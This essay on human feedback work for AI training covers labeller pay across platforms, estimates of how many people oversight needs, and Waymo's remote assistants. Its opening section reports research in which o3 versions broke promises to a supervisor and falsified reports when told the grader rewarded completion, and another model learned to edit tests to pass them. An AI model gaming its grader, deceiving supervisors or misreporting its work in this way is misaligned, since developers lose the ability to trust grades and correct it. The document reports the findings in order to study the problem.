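If feedback contained only random mistakes, developers could compensate by buying more of it. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a model can learn to produce whatever the grader rewards, even when it has also learned that the developer wants something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows the developer's intent behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

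The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model had learned about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy of each version learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

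In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it couldn't complete its coding task without the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

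The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, and in harmless choices of coding style. Over the training run, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

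Rewarding a model for cheating made it more likely to follow the grader's supposed preference. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained an open-weight OpenAI model on coding tasks where it learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. When choosing between two ways of writing a loop, the original model shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the one that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. The shift in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, rose from 2 points to 15 after similar training.

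The grader in these documents graded code automatically, so the experiment doesn't measure how models respond to human raters. The o3 results also come from a single training run, and training on invented documents might have changed the model in other ways. But a grader that applies a doctor's rubric, or a reward model built from hurried comparisons, also gives the model something to learn other than what the developer wants.

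More accurate grading would reduce the reward for such behaviour, but the developer couldn't tell from the grades which kind of model it had trained. When the late version of o3 had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, so an expert who read only those transcripts would have found little to correct.

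## The cases compared, and how many people will be needed

Since 2021, developers have bought human feedback from salaried labellers, freelancers, doctors and contestants. The pay column in the table below mixes take-home pay, advertised rates, company averages and prizes, because those are the figures buyers and vendors disclosed. Small differences between them therefore mean little.

| Case | Buyer | People | Pay | Location | Credential | Status | What happened |
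|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling violent and sexual text, 2021–22 | OpenAI, through Sama | About 36 | $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax | Nairobi | None | Employees | Ended eight months early |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | OpenAI | About 40 | Not published | Several countries | Screening test | Contractors | Trained one family of models |
| Crowd red-teaming, 2021–22 | Anthropic | 324 | $15 to $20 an hour | United States | None | Freelancers | Finished after eight months |
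| Remotasks, 2023 | Scale AI's customers | At least 10,000 | Sometimes under $1 an hour | Philippines | None | Freelancers | Rates had fallen sharply since 2021 |
| Rating search and Gemini, 2025 | Google, through GlobalLogic | 1,800 in January | $16 to $32 an hour | United States | None to a doctorate | Employees of GlobalLogic or agencies | Hundreds of layoffs by August |
| Grok tutors, 2025 | xAI | About 1,500 | Up to $65 an hour, specialists up to $100 | Not published | Mixed | Hired directly | About 500 dismissed |
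| HealthBench, 2025 | OpenAI | 262 | Not published | 60 countries | Physicians | Not published | A model applies their rubrics |
| Gray Swan contest, 2025 | Gray Swan and co-sponsors | Almost 2,000 | $86 each on average, in prizes | Online | None | Contestants | Organisers reused 4,700 attacks |
| Musen and Nova, 2025 | Meta, workers were told, through Mercor | Over 5,000 | $21 an hour, then $16 | Partly United States | None | Contractors | Cancelled, then offered again for less |
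| Outlier, 2026 | Scale AI's customers | 900,000 accounts, far fewer active | $30 to $50 an hour advertised for experts | 52 countries | Often a degree or a language | Contractors | Scale is moving towards AI applications |
| Mercor as a whole, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | 30,000 | $86 an hour on average, by its own account | About 80% in the United States | Often a profession | Contractors | Daily pay rose about 170% in nine months |
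| First seven labelling cities, 2026 | Chinese companies and public bodies | About 140,000 | About $5 an hour, advertised nationally | China | Optional certificate | Mostly unreported | The government added 32 cities |
| UK red team, 2026 | AI Security Institute | Probably well under 100 | £65,000 to £145,000 a year | Britain | Research record | Employees | Still recruiting in September |

In nearly every case the work was easy to end, whatever it paid, and it ended for very different reasons. Sama stopped working for its client, xAI wanted different feedback, and Anthropic's project was finished. Only the British institute offers something close to an ordinary career.

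The largest headcounts come from work that is barely oversight. Most people in the Chinese cities, on Remotasks and on Musen were labelling images, laser scans or video. Teams that judged or attacked a model's outputs usually had 40 to 2,000 members. A union organiser's estimate of 12,000 people across all of Google's suppliers would be a big exception.

There doesn't seem to be a sound worldwide survey of data workers, and adding up the figures in the table wouldn't replace one, because they count some people twice and leave out most vendors. PYMNTS notes that data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing US jobs, but a small occupation can grow quickly and still employ few people.

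### Does skill explain pay?

Platforms advertise different rates for similar work, which suggests that skill alone does not set pay. Every day, the job board AITraining.jobs collects the rates on the platforms' own job boards and takes each platform's median. Its rate card for 4 December 2026 compares ten kinds of work open to US residents. For the typical kind, the best-paying platform's median advertised rate was 4.35 times the worst-paying platform's.

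| Work | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and finance, worldwide | $12 (Welo Data) | $300 (Surge AI) | 25 |
| Law, medicine and finance, open to US residents | $24 (Volga Partners) | $300 (Surge AI) | 12.5 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) | 10 |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) | 7 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake) | 4.9 |
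| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) | 3.7 |
| Red-teaming, open to US residents | $50 (Mercor) | $150 (AfterQuery) | 3 |

These are advertised rates, not earnings, and the categories are broad. "Medicine and nursing" can include both a surgeon and a newly qualified nurse, so some of the fivefold gap surely reflects differences in skill. The $300 figure also looks odd, because no platform has a median above $180 in law, medicine or finance taken separately. Perhaps Surge was advertising for another profession that the board groups with these, or had too few adverts in each field for the board to list them.

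A ratio of best to worst also depends only on the highest- and lowest-paying platforms. For mathematics and science roles open to US residents, six of the platforms had median hourly rates of $37, $75, $90, $100, $105 and $114. The highest is three times the lowest, but without Invisible's $37 it would be only one and a half times. Most of these platforms seem to pay roughly similar rates for this work, with Invisible the exception.

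Pay varies less between fields than between platforms. Median pay was $90 an hour for both science and red-teaming roles open to US residents. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $60 for coding roles in all countries, and its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives $50 for all roles in all countries. This comparison exaggerates the platform's influence, because medians vary less than extremes. But a lawyer choosing between $20 and $141 an hour still has more to gain from finding the right platform than from another qualification.

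Location also matters, mainly because it limits who can apply. Of the roles on the board, 96% are remote, but only 18% are open to people anywhere in the world. A lawyer in Kenya may be able to do the work from home but not be eligible for it.

The board is a business and may earn a commission when somebody signs up through its links, which gives it a reason to make the work look attractive. It also counts adverts rather than people. One coding advert still open on 5 December was nine months old and may not have led to a single hire. If one advert offers $150 an hour and hires ten surgeons, and another offers $16 an hour and hires 5,000 taggers, the median advertised rate is $83, but the average worker gets about $16.27.

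Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* (2026) gives a lower estimate, an average of $31 an hour for American AI trainers in early 2026. That is much closer to the $15 median in the union survey than to the $86 that Mercor quotes for its own contractors. None of these figures accounts for unpaid waiting or weeks without a project.

### Is the workforce splitting in two?

Pay does not split cleanly between well-paid experts and poorly paid generalists, because the rate card also lists many experts at low rates. Accountants at $18 an hour and lawyers at $20 earn little more than GlobalLogic's generalists did, and Google's super raters with doctorates also earned little more.

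Exceptions at the top of the pay range are harder to find. AITraining.jobs' *Technical Interviewer, AI Expert* page lists a micro1 advert for a "Prompt & Response Evaluator" at $40 to $70 an hour. The job title describes ordinary rating, though micro1 may also ask for credentials. Katya's copywriting project at Mercor started at $45, and writing requires no licence. Generalists can earn good rates, but most known examples involve writing well or speaking a language that few applicants speak.

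Pay for AI trainers also has a middle range. Mercor estimates that a quarter of American AI trainers earn less than about $21 an hour, the typical one earns $25 to $33, a quarter earn more than $53 to $58, and a tenth earn over $100. These figures fit a long upper tail better than two separate groups, although a few percentiles could hide a gap, and Mercor doesn't publish the full distribution.

Differences in hours also make earnings hard to compare. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. This isn't conclusive evidence of a split, because the second contractor could have had a decent rate and only a few hours of work.

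The same problem affects the wage-bill share, one of the measures that would distinguish a split market from a mass occupation. Musen's 5,000 workers were about 17% of Mercor's contractors in October 2025. If they averaged 20 hours a week at $21 an hour, they received 20% of the payroll, which doesn't indicate a split. At five hours a week they would have received only 5%, and no one outside Mercor knows which figure is closer.

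Movement between the tiers matters most, and hardly anyone measures it. In most of the few known cases, workers did not move up. A graphic designer at Mercor went from producing design data to tagging videos, xAI dismissed generalists rather than training them as specialists, and a Kenyan labeller with eight years' experience found that ordinary employers saw no value in it. But Gray Swan invites successful contestants to paid projects, and JD.com retrained customer-service staff to correct its chatbot. These two cases show that workers can move up, though both organisations have a reason to publicise their successes.

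Generalists can't enter some specialist fields through rating work alone. Rating medical answers, for example, won't turn a generalist into a doctor. Other fields are more open, since a good rater of code can learn to write tests for it, and a good red-teamer can prove their skill by breaking a model. If vendors wanted more generalists to move into these open fields, they could let them take the same paid trials as credentialled applicants and publish how many pass.

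The tiers also share platforms more than two separate markets would. Mercor runs both, and PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform better known for ordinary crowdwork. The evidence so far points to a wide gap in pay, which depends on platform and country as well as skill, but not in job security, since rubric writers and video taggers lose their projects in much the same way.

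### A formula for demand

The number of full-time workers needed to judge AI outputs is

people = judgements per year × hours per judgement × share checked by people / 1,800

where 1,800 is roughly the number of hours in a full-time year. As an illustration, take a billion judgements a year, or about 32 a second.

| Time per judgement | People check 100% | People check 10% | People check 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
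| 1 minute | 9,300 | 930 | 93 |
| 10 minutes | 93,000 | 9,300 | 930 |
| 109 minutes, as for an expert review in GDPval | 1 million | 101,000 | 10,100 |

If each judgement takes ten minutes, the work amounts to anything from 930 full-time jobs, about the size of a single large office, to a sizeable occupation of 93,000, depending on the share that people check. The number of people would be higher, because many data workers do only a few hours a week. At ten hours a week for 50 weeks, it would take about 3,300 people to do the work of 930 full-time jobs.

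What share people need to check depends on the purpose. To find out how often a model is wrong, a developer needs only a random sample. If the true error rate is around 5% and the developer wants to know it to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the sample size is

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

That is about 300 hours of ten-minute judgements, or two months' work for one person. The work stays the same whether the model produces a million outputs or a billion. Each additional subject, language or model version needs its own sample, but even a thousand samples a year would require only about 170 people.

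Catching every mistake before it does harm takes much more checking than measuring the error rate. At an error rate of 5%, a billion outputs contain 50 million mistakes, and checking a random 1% of the outputs finds half a million of them at best. A hospital that knows its software misreads one scan in twenty still needs to find the misread scans, so somebody has to look at all the scans, or at least those the software can't safely clear. Mass employment in oversight therefore depends on uses where a single error can do serious harm and software can't identify the doubtful outputs.

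Falling AI prices can raise or lower the estimate. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If companies respond by producing 13 times as many outputs each year and people still check 1% of them, the 930 jobs become about 12,000 after one year and 157,000 after two.

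But cheaper AI also makes automated grading cheaper. A model grade that costs one cent today would cost less than a tenth of a cent in a year, while a rater's time would cost as much as before. If the share of outputs that people check falls as fast as the number of outputs grows, employment doesn't change. For routine judgements, the falling share probably has a stronger effect than the growing number of outputs, because output is no longer cheap if a person has to read it.

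The formula counts only people who judge individual outputs. A single expert-written rubric may apply to thousands of outputs, as in the break-even calculation for a $300 rubric, so demand for rubric writers depends on how many new problems developers want to teach their models.

### Waymo's remote assistants

Oversight of a system in use works differently, because a vehicle on the road can request help. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The assistants respond when a car requests information rather than watching it continuously, and the car's software can reject their advice.

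Keeping 70 posts filled day and night takes about 340 full-time workers (70 × 8,760 hours / 1,800). Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride uses less than two minutes of an assistant's time, including time spent waiting. This is already far less labour than one driver per car would require, although the figure leaves out the mechanics, cleaners and others Waymo employs.

Even here, part of the work has gone abroad, with about half of Waymo's assistants in the Philippines and half in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the team that handles crashes works only in the United States, and that only its members could move a stopped vehicle. Waymo therefore divides the work much as data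 vendors do, except that its assistants need a driving licence and pass background and drug checks.

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to say how often their cars need help, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo was the only one of the seven with assistants overseas. The report also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information, so human help can make things worse.

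Governments can directly influence the number of jobs. A California Legislature committee analysis recorded that, during debate on a robotaxi bill, SB 1246, the proposed staffing changed from one remote worker for every three vehicles to one for every five. For a fleet of 3,000, the one-to-five ratio would put 600 people on duty and require about 2,900 full-time workers, more than eight times what Waymo needs now. By June the bill required only enough staff to respond immediately to every call, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026).

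The case for a fixed ratio is that emergencies don't arrive evenly. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo vehicles, and emergency services trying to reach companies faced delays of up to 53 minutes, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. Seventy assistants would have had about 21 stalled cars each. The drawback of the ratio is that most of the 600 assistants would have little to do on a normal day.

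IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the bill has become law and that its rules on remote staff take effect in 2028. The version that Cortese's office describes requires remote drivers to work in the United States. This requirement may not bring the Philippine jobs back, because the bill's June text defined a remote driver as someone who steers or brakes, and Waymo says its assistants only advise.

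### Millions of teachers, or a few thousand

Mercor makes the boldest forecast about training work. When the company announced $350 million in new funding in October 2025, Foody wrote that "millions of people will spend the next decade teaching machines". A few months later he said Mercor would increase its number of contractors "by many orders of magnitude", as Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* reports. In July 2026 the company was still reporting 30,000 contractors, and an increase of two orders of magnitude would bring that to three million.

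Foody's reason is that AI still lacks much of the judgement that professionals use every day. In *A benchmark map of the US economy*, Mercor tried to measure how much of the economy's work developers have yet to test AI on. The paper starts from O*NET, a US government list of 923 occupations and the 18,797 tasks that make them up. An AI system matched questions from 29 benchmarks to these tasks, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it. Only 924 tasks, about 5%, met that threshold, and they came from 208 occupations.

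Coverage is very uneven. It includes 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics and five of seven in law, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Many questions cover lawyers' tasks, but almost none cover the tasks of legal secretaries and court clerks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

If developers filled these gaps, they would need many more kinds of worker than the bankers and physicists they recruit now. But Mercor chose the benchmarks, and it sells the data that would fill the gaps. It left out benchmarks that leading models already do well on and limited the number in each job family, and it acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look too low. Many of the missing tasks are physical, so a chatbot couldn't attempt them. A developer may also have bought private training data for a task that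 no public benchmark covers.

Filling the gap wouldn't necessarily take millions of people. Suppose developers wanted 100 rubrics for each of the 17,873 uncovered tasks, and each rubric took ten hours. The work would take about 18 million hours, or 10,000 people working full time for a year. A million people working ten hours a week would finish it in less than two weeks.

That assumes one set of rubrics for everyone. If ten developers each bought their own, and each wanted ten times as many rubrics to keep up with better models and with other countries' laws and languages, the work would rise a hundredfold, to a million years of full-time work. Spread over a decade, that is 100,000 full-time jobs, or about 360,000 people working ten hours a week. Foody's millions are conceivable, but only if developers keep buying several times this already generous amount.

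Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, argues that expensive training runs justify expensive tasks, so developers might buy better tasks, if not more of them. If a developer spends $2,000 on computing for a model to practise one task and $200 on the task itself, doubling the spending on the task raises the total by only 9%, from $2,200 to $2,400. The extra expert time is then worth buying if it makes the practice even a tenth more useful.

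The argument weakens if computing per task gets cheaper. If the $2,000 fell 13-fold, to about $154, doubling the spending on the task would raise the total by 56%. So far, developers have tended to spend such savings on larger training runs, and if they keep doing so, Mechanize's reasoning still holds. That reasoning favours long, careful work by a few specialists over quick judgements by a crowd, and also favours companies that sell costly environments.

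The opposite forecast is that demand falls once a model has learned a skill, as it did for the linguist at Mercor. New skills can replace the old ones for a while, but the list of things that models can't do is shrinking. This forecast benefits sellers of automated grading and developers who want investors to believe that their labour costs will shrink.

Handshake expects most white-collar jobs to include giving feedback to AI, which would make oversight part of ordinary jobs rather than a separate occupation. If a million office workers each spent 15 minutes a day correcting AI, they would do as much of this work as 31,000 full-time raters. Handshake has an interest in this forecast, because it places students and graduates in jobs and would like them to see AI training as useful experience. But the forecast is plausible, because employees who use AI already correct its drafts, and their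 employers don't pay extra for it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers a more general reason to expect demand for human judgement to last. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) In its model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing and knowledge accumulate, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. As producing work becomes nearly free, the ability to check it and take responsibility for it becomes the scarce input. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect companies to have people set the intention at the start of a process and verify the result at the end, with machines doing the work in between.

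If they are right, the gains will go to people whose verification others will accept, such as auditors, insurers and licensed professionals. But scarcity raises the price of verification without necessarily increasing the number of people who do it. An insurer that covers a company's AI-written contracts could have lawyers read a sample, set the premium from the error rate and pay for the mistakes they miss. It would employ a few well-paid lawyers, and nobody would read most of the contracts.

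In the model, human time also limits checking, but this holds only while software can't do the checking. Doctors already agree with an AI grader about as often as with each other on HealthBench's criteria, and computers can verify a formal proof without human judgement. Responsibility is harder to hand over, because a court can hold a surgeon or a company liable but not an AI model. Somebody will therefore have to sign for the result even where a machine has checked it, though one signature can cover many outputs.
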